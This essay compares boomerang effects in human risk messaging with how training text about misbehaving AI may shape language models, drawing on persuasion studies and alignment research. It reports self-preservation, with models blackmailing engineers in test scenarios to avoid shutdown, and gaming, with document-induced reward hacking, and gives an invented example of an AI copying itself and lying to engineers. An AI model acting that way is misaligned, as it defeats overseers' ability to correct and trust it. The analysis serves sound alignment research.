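# Boomerang effects in human risk communication as an analogy for AI training text

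## What a boomerang effect is and why it is compared with training on text

In persuasion research, a boomerang effect occurs when a message moves its audience in the opposite direction from the one its author intended. A typical case would be an anti-smoking film that leads more teenagers to take up smoking. Psychologists were describing such reversals by the 1950s, and communication researchers have since reported them for health campaigns, political advertising and television comedy.

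A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude or Gemini, learns by predicting text, including many warnings about AI systems that lie, cheat or resist shutdown. In the last few years, some researchers have come to suspect that these warnings may backfire in a similar way, by teaching models the behavior they warn against. The research on people is much older and explains in some detail how warnings backfire, so it is a natural place to look for explanations. It can also mislead, because a human reader and a language model may reach the same result for quite different reasons.

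### Telling a boomerang from a failure

In their literature review *The Boomerang Effect*, Byrne and Hart (2009) describe a boomerang as a strategic message, constructed to have a particular effect, that has the opposite effect. A message that has no effect is not a boomerang. Their example is a lesson meant to make children want advertised products less, which boomerangs if a child ends up wanting the product more than they would have without the lesson.

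Nobody can observe the same child both with and without the lesson, so researchers need a comparison. Byrne and Hart accept three, which are not equally good: the same person before the message, other people who received a different message, and other people who received none.

The simplest way to detect a boomerang effect is to compare people's views before and after they see a message. Zhao (2017), in *Testing a Dual Path Framework of the Boomerang Effect*, imagines a student who thinks a 10% rise in tuition is fair, reads an argument for 30%, and then favours no rise, a boomerang of minus ten points. But asking people for their views beforehand can make them monitor their own answers, so Zhao used a control group instead. Over a longer campaign, age also affects the comparison, because more teenagers try cigarettes as they grow older, whatever they have watched.

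Comparing two messages shows only which one works better. A stern warning may do worse than a mild one even if both do better than no warning. In *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020) point out this problem in a well-known earlier experiment, in which older adults misremembered a myth as a fact more often after repeated corrections than after a single one. The experiment had no baseline group, so it could not show whether repeated corrections had backfired or merely worked less well. Ecker and his co-authors therefore included people in their own study who saw neither the false claims nor the corrections.

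How much such a group can change the reading of a result is clear from a 1992 experiment that Zhao recounts. Women chose between two men after reading some basic information about them, and one group also received a message insisting that they had no choice but to pick candidate A. Of that group, 14% picked him. Taken alone, the figure suggests a feeble message that still won over one woman in seven. Among women who received no message, however, 56% picked him. The message had cost candidate A 42 percentage points. (Zhao adds a caution: a forced choice between two options makes a boomerang easier to find than a continuous scale does.)

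Even with a good control group, researchers can miss differences in how people respond to a message if they look only at the average. Hart and Nisbet (2012), in *Boomerang Effects in Science Communication*, gave 240 adults simulated news stories about the health effects of climate change and found a boomerang effect on support for climate policy only among Republicans. Gans (2020), in *How Public Health Campaigns Promote Public Health Disparities*, compared a directive health message with a neutral one among 250 people. The study found no overall effect, but the directive message widened the gap between those least and most engaged with their health. This would be a boomerang effect only if the least engaged people did worse than their counterparts in the control group.

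A control group does not reveal the cause either. *Changes in adolescents’ and parents’ intakes of sugar-sweetened beverages, fruit and vegetables*, the report of a randomised school trial, describes a boomerang effect in how much soft drink the pupils' mothers consumed, and offers four explanations. The mothers may have resented the advice, learned from it how much other people drink, or begun to report their own intake more accurately, or the result may have been due to chance. The first two mechanisms might have parallels in a language model. If either of the other two explanations is correct, the advice did not make the mothers drink more.

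### How a warning goes wrong

Byrne and Hart sort the mechanisms into two paths. People either take in harmful elements of a message and so take in less of what was intended, or they understand the message and resist it. The American comedy *All in the Family* illustrates the first path. Critics expected it to reduce bigotry, but bigoted viewers thought the show's bigot was telling the truth. For the second path, Byrne and Hart cite an experiment in which some college students, especially men who drank often, drank more after a message telling them to abstain. Similar students who were advised to drink in moderation did not.

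Hart and Nisbet later restated the framework as a competition among the parts of a message for the receiver's attention. The receiver can focus on an idea that the sender never meant to raise instead of the intended message.

Four groups of mechanisms matter for the comparison with AI. Three belong mainly to the path of misdirected attention:

- Reported commonness: a complaint that everybody litters informs people that littering is normal.
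- Lost warning labels: people remember a claim and forget that it came marked as false or wrong.
- Imitation of detail: a vivid account of an act supplies an example to copy, and sometimes a method.

Reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that a message seems to threaten, belongs to the path of resistance. Curiosity about forbidden things also fits there, but less well, because a person can be curious without resisting anyone.

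In *Persuasive Backfiring*, Stibe and Cugelman (2016) identified some of the same groups using examples from practice. They asked colleagues for programmes that had backfired, received 47 responses and kept 30, excluding programmes that had merely failed to motivate anyone. Their twelve categories include "reverse norming" (reporting that a behaviour is common), "anti-modeling" (reminding people of a bad habit and so prompting it) and "defiance arousing". The categories don't include forgotten warning labels, an idea that comes from research on memory. Examples collected by asking colleagues can show how backfires vary but not how often they happen.

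### How developers train a language model

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that this token becomes more probable. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂, and so on, the quantity that training reduces is

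loss = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The actual next token adds about 0.7 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if the model gave it one in a hundred. The formula has no separate term for truth or approval, so an author's judgement of an act affects the loss only as more words to predict.

Developers train models on text in stages. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch to study the effect of text about AI. The amounts of text they used give an idea of the relative sizes of the stages.

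| Stage | What the model learns from | Amount in Tice and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | General web text | 500 billion tokens |
| Midtraining | Longer documents, selected higher-quality text, some multiple-choice questions | 50 billion tokens |
| Post-training, by example | Conversations with good answers | 2.15 million conversations |
| Post-training, by preference | Pairs of answers, one better than the other | 270,000 pairs |

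After midtraining, developers have a base model, which can continue any text, whether a recipe or a villain's speech. Post-training turns it into an assistant with a fairly steady character. The large companies also use reinforcement learning at this stage. The model attempts tasks, each attempt is scored, and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Tice and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning. The boundary between midtraining and post-training is not sharp. *Claude is now alignment pretrained*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that whether extra training on documents counts as midtraining or as the start of post-training depends mostly on how many documents there are and how strongly each one changes the model.

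Much of the relevant research adds synthetic documents, written to order by other language models, to the training data. Tice and colleagues generated almost 15 million of them, about 11 billion tokens, in the form of research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, an account of work on Google's Gemini, describes forum threads and emails about a world in which Gemini has the desired traits, which it contrasts with ordinary chat examples in which the assistant displays them. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found that documents taught a model facts about itself better than the same content recast as questions and answers. They attribute this to the model having already learned most of what it knows about the world from documents.

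### Why warnings came under suspicion

A statement in a training document can affect a model's behaviour even when the prompt doesn't repeat it. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes how researchers trained a model on sentences stating that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When a prompt later told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, reports that documents discussing an AI's habit of gaming its scores made a model more likely to do the same, even though they contained no demonstrations of it.

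If models pick up facts about chatbots in this way, they may also pick up the expectation that AI systems scheme. This hypothesis is called self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what developers and users intend. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has come to accept a form of it. Its models had blackmailed engineers in fictional test scenarios to avoid shutdown, with Claude Opus 4 doing so up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. In a public statement quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

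The evidence for this is only suggestive. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude misbehaved more when the AI in a scenario had some other name, as one would expect if the model fell back on general expectations about AI once it was outside its trained character. They also found that stories about well-behaved AI reduced misbehaviour. But this does not show what caused the misbehaviour, and they say only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction. Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who has argued for taking the hypothesis seriously, still called it "pretty hypothetical" when speaking to Transformer. The new misbehaviour may resemble old predictions because the predictions were good, or because researchers find only what they look for.

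The text in question includes alignment papers and news coverage as well as novels with AI villains, according to Transformer, which notes that its own article would have to be removed. Most people who write such text disapprove of what they describe, so it resembles a warning to humans. The comparison is inexact because someone who writes a paper about deceptive AI is addressing other people and may never have considered the model as a reader. Stibe and Cugelman would call this "mistargeting", in which one group misreads a message meant for another. Byrne and Hart's definition therefore fits strictly only when someone writes or selects a warning in order to improve a model. When the text was not meant for the model, the useful part of the definition is the comparison with no message.

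Researchers can make that comparison with models. Tice and colleagues trained one model on ordinary web text, another on text from which they had removed most discussion of AI, and two more with synthetic documents added. This gives a cleaner contrast than a public health campaign can, but each run took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip, so they trained only one model per condition. Their error bars show how much the answers vary with the wording of the question, but not how much they would vary between training runs.

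### Portrayal and framing

A document about AI misbehaviour contains both a description of what AI systems do, called its portrayal, and a judgement of that behaviour, called its framing. The two are easy to confuse. In the study of social norms, the nearest counterparts are beliefs about what others do and beliefs about what others approve of. An invented example in three versions keeps the portrayal fixed and changes the framing.

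> Endorsing: An AI system learned that its engineers would replace it on Friday. Sensibly, it copied itself to a second server, and when they asked about the extra traffic, it blamed a backup. Other systems should follow its example.

> Neutral: An AI system learned that its engineers would replace it on Friday. It copied itself to a second server, and when they asked about the extra traffic, it blamed a backup.

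> Condemning: An AI system learned that its engineers would replace it on Friday. It inexcusably copied itself to a second server, and when the engineers asked about the extra traffic, it blamed a backup. No system should follow its example.

If a model learns only how AI systems behave, the three versions should have the same effect. If it also learns from the narrator's judgement, the condemning version should do less harm than the endorsing one, and might even do some good. A story in which the system helps its engineers install the replacement would change the portrayal itself, whatever the narrator thought of it.

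Real documents usually mix condemnation with portrayal. An author who condemns something an AI did is likely to add that AI systems do it all the time, which is a claim about behaviour and so part of the portrayal. Experiments can mix the two as well. Tice and colleagues varied what the AI did in their synthetic documents, so their results are mainly about portrayal, but the documents also explained why the AI avoided the alternative. Kutasov and colleagues came closer to separating the two by comparing documents about what Anthropic wants Claude to be like with documents about what Claude tends to be like, but they measured how well the model learned its intended character, not whether condemnation protects it.

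### When a human mechanism carries over

A mechanism from human psychology applies to language models only if each of its steps has a counterpart in training and an experiment on models shows the result it predicts. Each step needs a counterpart because different mechanisms can produce the same outcome. Resentment, learning a norm or more careful reporting could each have produced the figure for the mothers in the school trial, and misbehavior in a model trained on warnings is no easier to interpret. In reactance, for instance, a perceived threat to one's freedom causes anger, which leads to an act that restores the freedom. Anyone who applies reactance to pretraining has to say what corresponds to the threat, the anger and the restoring act.

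The experiment is needed because plausible reasoning can still lead to the wrong answer. Tice and colleagues found that a model trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI was less misaligned after post-training than the model trained without them, although before post-training it had done somewhat worse on questions close to those documents. Testing the claim that condemnation fails to protect a model requires documents that portray AI in the same way but frame that portrayal differently, along with a model trained on none of them.

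## How a language model learns from a document that condemns AI misbehaviour

Suppose an author writes a longer, 500-token version of the story about the AI system that copied itself to a second server, then adds a warning of about 20 tokens at the end: "What this system did was plainly wrong, and no other AI system should ever follow its bad example." A developer then includes the whole document in a model's pretraining data.

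### The warning's share of the loss

Because the loss is a sum over tokens, it splits into a part for the account and a part for the warning:

loss = −[log p(x₁) + … + log p(x₅₀₀ | x₁, …, x₄₉₉)] − [log p(x₅₀₁ | x₁, …, x₅₀₀) + … + log p(x₅₂₀ | x₁, …, x₅₁₉)]

Suppose the account has 500 tokens with an average loss of 2.5 each, and the warning has 20 tokens with an average loss of 3 each. The account then contributes 1,250 to the total loss and the warning contributes 60, or 4.6%. The warning's real share may be smaller, because warnings tend to use stock phrases that a model predicts easily. If its average loss were 1 per token, its share would be 1.6%.

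A small share of the loss need not mean a small influence, because a few surprising words can change a model more than many predictable ones. The position of the warning matters too. During training, the model predicts each token from the real text before it, regardless of what the model would have written itself. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) calls this teacher forcing. A warning that comes after the account therefore doesn't affect the account's 500 loss terms, which would be the same if the author had ended by praising the escape. A warning at the top of the document is part of the preceding text for all 500 predictions, so the model can learn the misdeed as something that follows a warning. Methods that confine bad behaviour to a marked context rely on this.

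### A warning is more text to predict

An assistant that reads "no AI system should follow this example" in its prompt will probably comply, because post-training rewards models for following instructions in prompts. Pretraining on the same sentence only makes a model more likely to write such a warning after a story about AI misbehaviour.

A model trained on insecure code labelled with a warning can learn to write the warning and then the insecure code underneath it. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, further trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, on programs with security holes. Before this training, 16.7% of the model's answers to test requests contained such holes. After training on insecure code presented as correct, 83.3% did. When the insecure examples carried warnings such as "DO NOT USE", 76.7% did, and every answer included the warning.

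The result is less conclusive than it looks. The rates of insecure code are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about thirty answers per training set. A sample that small could easily miss a protective effect of 20 percentage points. Enkhbayar also found, in a second small model, that an internal feature associated with running code was about equally active with and without the warning. Enkhbayar concluded that such models do not separate describing an act from performing it. But the model was writing insecure code in both cases, so a feature for code should be active in both.

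Insecure code is itself the misdeed, while a story about an escaping AI only describes one. The experiment's closest condition to such a story used prose about security holes without any code. After that training, 10 of 30 answers (33.3%) were insecure, compared with 5 of 30 before, a difference that could be due to chance.

### What there is to learn from the document

The document about the escaping AI supports at least three lessons, each of which would improve the model's predictions on similar text:

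- AI systems copy themselves when engineers plan to replace them. Given the opening of a new story of this kind, the model assigns more probability to another escape.
- People who write such accounts disapprove of the escape. The model assigns more probability to "inexcusable" when it continues text by a similar author.
- The act and the disapproval go together. After an escape the model expects censure, and after censure it expects to hear of an escape or something like it.

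The disapproval does not weaken the first lesson, because an author who writes that a system "inexcusably copied itself" is still asserting that it copied itself. Condemnation differs in this way from a label that marks a claim as false.

There is good evidence that models learn judgements from text. *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021) reports that BERT, an early language model, represented actions along a "moral direction" running from things one should do to things one should not, with killing people at the far end. Nobody had trained BERT specifically on moral questions. BERT does not take actions, so the finding does not show whether a model avoids actions it represents as wrong.

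Models can also infer who is likely to be writing. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, built an artificial encyclopedia in which each article had a single author. One third of the authors believed one set of propositions, one third believed another, and the rest believed everything in both sets, contradictions included. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles without author labels. A simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. When Andreas set the internal state to the average for the first type, 89% of the articles the network produced were consistent with that type's beliefs. The network's output as a whole did not reflect one consistent set of beliefs, but the network could continue a text in line with the beliefs of whichever author the text so far suggested.

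### When framing changes the prediction

The encyclopedia is a mixture of authors, and a corpus of stories about AI is, in the same sense, a mixture of framings. Let c be the context, meaning everything in the prompt, and let f stand for a framing, such as condemning or approving. Then

p(action | c) = Σ_f p(action | f, c) × p(f | c)

The probability of an action is the average of its probabilities under each framing, weighted by how strongly the context points to that framing. This follows from the rules of probability, so it holds whether or not a model calculates the parts separately.

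A toy corpus, with numbers invented for illustration, contains 1,000 stories in which engineers are about to replace an AI system. In 900 of them, the system sabotages the replacement and the narrator condemns it. In the other 100, the system helps the engineers and the narrator approves. A model that has learned this corpus perfectly receives a prompt about an AI assistant facing replacement.

If nothing in the prompt indicates a framing, the two framings keep the weights they have in the corpus, so the probability of sabotage is 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1, or 90%. If the narrators of the 900 stories applauded the sabotage instead of condemning it, every narrator in the corpus would approve, but 90% of the stories would still contain sabotage. The model would therefore still predict it with a probability of 90%.

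A clue in the prompt about the narrator's attitude changes the probability of sabotage. Suppose the prompt's wording is r times as likely in stories with an approving narrator as in stories with a condemning one. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a condemning framing fall from 9:1 to 9:r, and the probability of sabotage becomes 9 / (9 + r).

| Prompt | r | Sabotage, if narrators condemn it | Sabotage, if narrators applaud it |
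|---|---|---|---|
| No clue to the framing | 1 | 90% | 90% |
| Somewhat like the approving stories | 9 | 50% | 90% |
| Very like the approving stories | 81 | 10% | 90% |
| Like the opening of a cautionary tale | 1/11 | 99% | 90% |

The last column stays at 90% because a clue about the narrator is useless when all narrators approve. Condemnation helps in the toy corpus by setting the misdeeds apart from the good deeds, so that a suitable prompt can elicit one group without the other. This works only if the two groups are framed differently and the prompt resembles the text around the good deeds. If the narrator complained about everything an AI does, helpful or not, the model would be back at 90%. Condemnation makes the prediction worse if the prompt resembles a cautionary tale.

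Real corpora offer many other clues, such as whether a text is fiction and what kind of AI it is about, but we can still ask which row of the table a deployed assistant is in. Ordinary post-training consists largely of helpful conversations, so it should push the model towards the third row. The tests in which Claude blackmailed engineers may have pushed it towards the fourth. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated those prompts as the opening of a dramatic story. If they are right, condemning AI misbehaviour in training text does the least to prevent it in situations that closely resemble stories about dangerous AI.

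### From statements to behaviour

The formula assumes that sentences about AI systems affect what a model does when it is addressed as an AI system. The German-speaking chatbot Pangolin comes from the first tests of such out-of-context reasoning. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) invented seven chatbots and trained GPT-3 on descriptions of them, without any examples of their answers. They then asked the model to answer as each chatbot, using prompts that gave its name but not its task.

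The experiment failed at first. After training on 300 copies of each description, GPT-3 performed the right task at most 6% of the time, against 2% for the untrained model, a difference the researchers attributed to noise. Training on 300 paraphrases of each description instead raised the figure to 17%. When the prompt named only the company behind the chatbot, the model had to combine two facts from different documents, and the best model succeeded 9% of the time. Larger models were better at acting on the descriptions, but even the smallest could learn to recite them, so a model may be able to repeat many claims about how AI systems behave while acting on few of them.

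Worryingly, text about AI misbehaviour seems to meet this need for paraphrases. The web contains thousands of versions of the story of an AI that resists shutdown, told as news, fiction, research and jokes. These are much closer to the 300 paraphrases than to the 300 copies.

In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues showed that a description can supply a behaviour that a later reward then strengthens. They gave a model up to 1 point for a cheerful film review and 10 points for replying in German, using a prompt that named Pangolin but didn't mention German. Models that had trained on the descriptions of Pangolin soon replied in German 88% of the time, while models that had trained on the same data without Pangolin never learned to do so.

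A later paper, *Tell, don't show* (2023), distinguishes two ways out-of-context reasoning could happen. The model may recall facts and reason from them while it answers, or it may have already worked out the consequences during training. Either way, it may leave no written reasoning to inspect. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) recounts two further results. Models inferred a concept from scattered data points, none of which was enough to identify it, and models trained to prefer risky options described themselves as risky. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, Evans (2026) reserves the term for conclusions that take non-trivial reasoning, such as naming the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born without writing out any steps.

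Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalization or Hallucination* that the same mechanism, association between concepts, produces both sound and false inferences from new facts. The concepts need not be causally linked. A model trained on text that often mentions "AI system" near "sabotage" could connect the two even if no real system like it had ever sabotaged anything.

### The assistant as a character

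The prompt referred to Pangolin by name. Most text about dangerous AI is about HAL 9000, "a superintelligence" or some earlier model, so something else has to connect it to the assistant that answers a user. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by three researchers at Anthropic, gives the most developed account of this connection. It compares a pretrained model to an author who can write many characters. Post-training selects one of these, the Assistant, and refines it. One of the first things the model learns about the Assistant is that it is an AI, so the model bases the rest of the character partly on the AIs in its training text.

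The Pangolin result is unsurprising on this account. Conversations in post-training give the model evidence about what the Assistant is like, and so does a plain statement in a document. Tice and colleagues describe a similar idea, a base model's "alignment prior", which is the range of aligned and misaligned behaviour the model draws on when a prompt casts it in a particular role. In the formula above, this is p(action | c), where c is a line such as "You are an AI assistant".

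Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". The AI that turns the world into paperclips is a stock figure in writing about AI risk, and it is hard to think of anything in Claude's post-training that would reward an interest in paperclips. The example shows that the model draws on such writing when prompted to portray a villainous AI. It gives no reason to think that the model would portray itself as one unprompted, because the researchers' opening words had already given the Assistant a secret goal.

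The authors are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains. There are also signs that the model and the character are only loosely connected. After training Claude models on documents about Claude's intended values, Kutasov and colleagues got different answers when they asked what Claude thinks than when they asked "what do you think".

### The case for the writer's values

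An assistant trained on a document that condemns AI misbehaviour could come to resemble either the AI in the document or the person who wrote it. The argument so far has assumed that it resembles the AI, but there is also a reasonable case for the writer. The writer produced every word, including the description of the AI, and Andreas gives reasons to think that models infer a writer's beliefs and aims in order to predict such words. A helpful assistant that explains things and weighs right and wrong also has more in common with someone who writes a paper on deceptive AI than with the system the paper describes. If the assistant takes after the writer, more condemnation in the training text should make it behave better.

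The best support for this comes from a training set in which Claude only gave advice. Kutasov and colleagues wrote conversations in which a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or evading oversight, and the assistant explained what would be right. Training on these conversations reduced misbehaviour from 22% to about 1% in tests where the model itself had to act, so practice in judging other people's conduct evidently changed the model's own. Training on examples of the assistant simply declining to misbehave reduced it only to 15%, even though those scenarios were much closer to the tests.

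But in those conversations the assistant judged someone else's conduct, whereas in a newspaper story about a rogue AI the journalist judges the AI. The advice result supports training on documents that condemn AI misbehaviour in general only if the model applies the journalist's verdict to the assistant, which is the point in dispute. Some of the documents that Tice and colleagues wrote about well-behaved AI avoid this problem because the AI in them considers the harmful option and rejects it. The AI is then both the character and the judge, so the model learns good conduct whichever role it imitates.

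A model can also learn a disapproving rule and still break it. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) used documents, example answers and rewards to teach an open model a set of rules, one of which was to avoid helping anyone cause serious harm. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. By the end it answered them about as often as a model that had never learned the rules. The remaining effect of the rules was mostly on how the model justified its answers. In 92% of its harmful answers, it first reasoned that the rules did not apply, for example because a home-made blade was only a small weapon, compared with 34% for the other model. Direct reward for bad behaviour is a much stronger pressure than anything in a news story, so the experiment does not refute the case for the writer's values. But it shows that a model can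 keep the language of disapproval while doing what it disapproves of, much as Enkhbayar's model wrote "DO NOT USE" above its insecure code.

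## Warnings that say the behaviour is common

People who want the public to take a problem seriously often start by saying how widespread it is. In *Managing social norms for persuasive impact*, Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues (2006) give several American examples, including an announcement that 3,000 young people become regular smokers every day and an advertisement in which a cartoon owl complains that the country will produce more litter than ever. They argue that people learn from such appeals both that the behaviour is bad and that many others do it, and that learning how common it is can cancel the effect of the warning.

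Articles that condemn AI misbehaviour often say that it is common, and for a language model that claim may be the most harmful part of the warning.

### Two kinds of social norm

The theory behind this argument comes from Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*. They thought earlier research on social norms had given mixed results partly because "norm" has two meanings. A descriptive norm is what most people do. It influences behaviour because what others do is evidence of what works, and copying them saves thought. An injunctive norm is what most people approve or disapprove of, and it influences behaviour through the prospect of reward or punishment. The two usually agree, since people mostly do what they approve of, but they conflict on a littered street, where many people have evidently dropped litter even though most disapprove of it.

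The theory also holds that a norm guides action mainly while a person is attending to it. Someone who firmly believes that littering is wrong may still drop a leaflet because the rubbish on the ground has drawn their attention to what others do. A warning could therefore backfire by drawing attention to how common a behaviour is, even if it doesn't change anyone's view of right and wrong.

Cialdini and colleagues tested the theory in a hospital car park. They either cleaned the floor or covered it with handbills, sweet wrappers, cigarette ends and paper cups. As 139 visitors walked back to their cars, each met a research assistant who either dropped a handbill or walked past carrying nothing. The visitors then found handbills under their own windscreen wipers, with no bin in sight.

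In the littered car park, 32% of visitors dropped their handbill when the assistant had only walked past, and 54% did when the assistant had littered. In the clean car park, the figures were 14% and 6%. Simple imitation cannot explain the drop from 14% to 6%. The researchers' explanation was that the falling handbill made people look at the floor, and those who saw a clean floor inferred that hardly anyone litters there. Neither the rise in the littered car park nor the drop in the clean one was statistically significant by itself, but the difference between the two effects was. A later experiment with 484 residents of a student hall supported the explanation more clearly. When the floor by the mailboxes was clean, 10.7% littered. When it held one conspicuous piece of rubbish, a hollowed-out watermelon rind, only 3.6% did. When there was a lot of other litter around the rind, 26.7% did.

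The researchers then swept the litter in the car park into three piles, which still showed that people litter there but suggested that somebody disapproved. After seeing the assistant drop a handbill, 18% of visitors littered among the piles, compared with 45% among scattered litter. When the assistant dropped nothing, the figures were 29% and 33%. Sweeping also makes a floor look cleaner, so the experiment does not perfectly isolate the effect of disapproval. Still, it closely resembles a text that reports a behaviour as common and condemns it, and here the disapproval seems to have had the stronger effect.

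### The signs at Petrified Forest

The best-known test of a warning about a common misdeed took place in Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona. The park's signs told visitors that it lost 14 tons of fossil wood a year to theft, mostly one small piece at a time. Cialdini and colleagues put up their own signs at the start of three paths and laid marked pieces of wood along the way. On weekends over five weeks, 2,655 visitors walked past. The researchers changed the signs every two hours and counted the missing pieces.

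| Main wording of the sign | Pictures | Pieces laid out | Pieces taken | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Please don't remove the petrified wood from the park" | A thief, with a red prohibition symbol over the hand | 300 | 5 | 1.67% |
| "Please leave petrified wood in the park" | A visitor admiring and photographing the wood | 300 | 16 | 5.33% |
| "Many past visitors have removed the petrified wood from the park" | Three thieves | 240 | 19 | 7.92% |
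| "The vast majority of past visitors have left the petrified wood in the park" | Three visitors admiring and photographing the wood | 300 | 15 | 5.00% |

(The paper reports the rates, and the numbers of pieces taken follow from them. A rainstorm cost the third sign one of its sessions.)

Visitors took the most wood where the sign described past thefts, as the theory predicts. But every path had a sign, so nobody knows how much they would have taken without one. All four signs reduced theft if the usual rate was 10%, but increased it if the rate was 1%. The study therefore does not by itself show a boomerang effect, although its abstract describes descriptive information as the most likely to "increase theft".

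Even the comparison between the signs is based on only 55 stolen pieces. The sign about past thefts did significantly worse than the other three signs combined, but not significantly worse than the sign about the honest majority. The tests also treat each piece as a separate event, although one visitor may have taken several.

The result is also hard to apply to text that condemns misbehaviour, because no sign in the experiment both described theft as common and plainly told visitors not to steal. The sign about past thefts mentioned the damage to the park but did not ask anyone to leave the wood alone.

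The park's own complaint was accurate but gave a misleading impression. With about a million visitors a year, a small minority of thieves can remove tons of wood. In the experiment, at most 55 of the 2,655 visitors took a marked piece, or about 2%. Cialdini and colleagues point to a similar distortion in a school programme against drinking, in which pupils practised refusing classmates who urged them to drink. The pupils came away believing that drinking was more common among their peers than they had thought. (The same suspicion later fell on the American government's anti-drug advertising.)

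The park's administrators kept the signs because they trusted visitors' answers over the experiment. Visitors had told rangers that hearing about the scale of the thefts would make them less likely to steal. Such answers may be unreliable. In *Normative Social Influence is Underdetected*, Nolan, Schultz and colleagues (2008) surveyed 810 Californians about saving energy. Respondents' beliefs about what other people did predicted their own behaviour better than other relevant beliefs did, yet they rated other people's behaviour as their least important reason for saving energy.

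### The household energy study

In *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2007) combined the two kinds of norm in one message. They read the electricity meters of 290 homes in San Marcos, California, and twice left a note on each door giving the household's recent use, the neighbourhood average and tips for saving energy. Half the households, chosen at random, also got a hand-drawn face, happy if they had used less than the average and sad if they had used more.

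| Households | Message | Daily use before (kWh) | Daily use after first note (kWh) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below average | Average only | 10.38 | 11.27 | +0.89 |
| Below average | Average and happy face | 10.34 | 10.58 | +0.24 |
| Above average | Average only | 21.47 | 20.25 | −1.22 |
| Above average | Average and sad face | 20.63 | 18.91 | −1.72 |

Households that used less electricity than average, and were told only the average, then used almost 9% more. Those that were also shown a happy face had no significant rise. Schultz and colleagues conclude that people move toward the average from both sides, so a campaign that reduces a behaviour among people above the average can also increase it among people below, unless it adds a sign of approval.

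However, all the households learned the average, so there was no group without a message for comparison. This matters because extreme first measurements tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, an effect called regression to the mean. Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology*, warn that it can produce false conclusions in studies of conformity. A family that spent part of the first fortnight on holiday would count as a low user and then use more electricity on its return, whatever its note said. Similarly, households that used unusually large amounts in the first fortnight would tend to use less afterwards. One would therefore expect the rise among low users and the fall among high users even if the notes had no effect.

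Chance decided which low users got a happy face, so regression to the mean cannot explain why those who got one differed from those who did not. But Schultz and colleagues tested each group against its own earlier use and did not report a direct comparison of the two. A rough comparison from their figures shows that, after the first note, use rose by 0.65 kWh a day more in the group without the face than in the group with it (standard error about 0.45), a difference that could easily be chance. In the weeks after the second note, the gap was 0.88 (standard error about 0.43), which is on the edge of conventional significance. The study's support for the claim that approval cancels a boomerang effect is therefore weaker than its fame suggests.

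*The power of regression to the mean* (2015) reported two experiments with students, one on eating fruit and the other on unhealthy snacks, that included the control groups missing from the original study. Half the students learned how they compared with the norm and half got no message. The messages had no effect on behaviour in either experiment. Because these experiments studied food rather than electricity use, they do not prove that the original rise was an artefact, but they show that the original design could not rule that out.

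### Later trials and reviews

A much larger test soon followed the energy study. The company Opower sent households reports comparing their electricity use with that of similar homes nearby, with a message of approval for low use. J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, reports in *Opower* that twelve utilities randomly assigned nearly 600,000 households to receive the reports or serve as controls. Allcott (2011), in *Social norms and energy conservation*, estimated that the average programme cut consumption by 2.0%. This is good evidence that such reports have a small effect on what people do. We can learn little from it about the boomerang effect, because the reports included approval and advice as well as the comparison, and an overall fall can hide a rise in some homes.

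Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2018) describe one such rise in a retrospective article. In a reanalysis of Opower data, the reports increased consumption among politically conservative households that already used more than the norm, gave nothing to environmental groups and did not pay for renewable energy. These households moved away from the average, unlike the low users in San Marcos, who had moved towards it. Schultz and colleagues suggest that the conservative households saw energy savers as a group they did not want to resemble. If so, the effect of a descriptive norm depends on whose behaviour it describes.

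Research on health has been more discouraging. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* (Papakonstantinou, Flecke and colleagues, 2025) combined 89 randomised studies with 85,759 participants. The messages had a small average effect, which disappeared once the researchers corrected for publication bias, the tendency of successful studies to be published more often. *Authority endorsements backfire and social norms fail to increase vaccination intent*, a pre-registered study in Kazakhstan, reports the meta-analysis's average effect as 0.14 standard deviations before the correction and 0.01 after it. Norm messages had no effect in the Kazakhstan study either, although it cites research in 23 countries in which they increased acceptance of COVID-19 vaccines. People may rely more on what others do when their own opinions are still forming.

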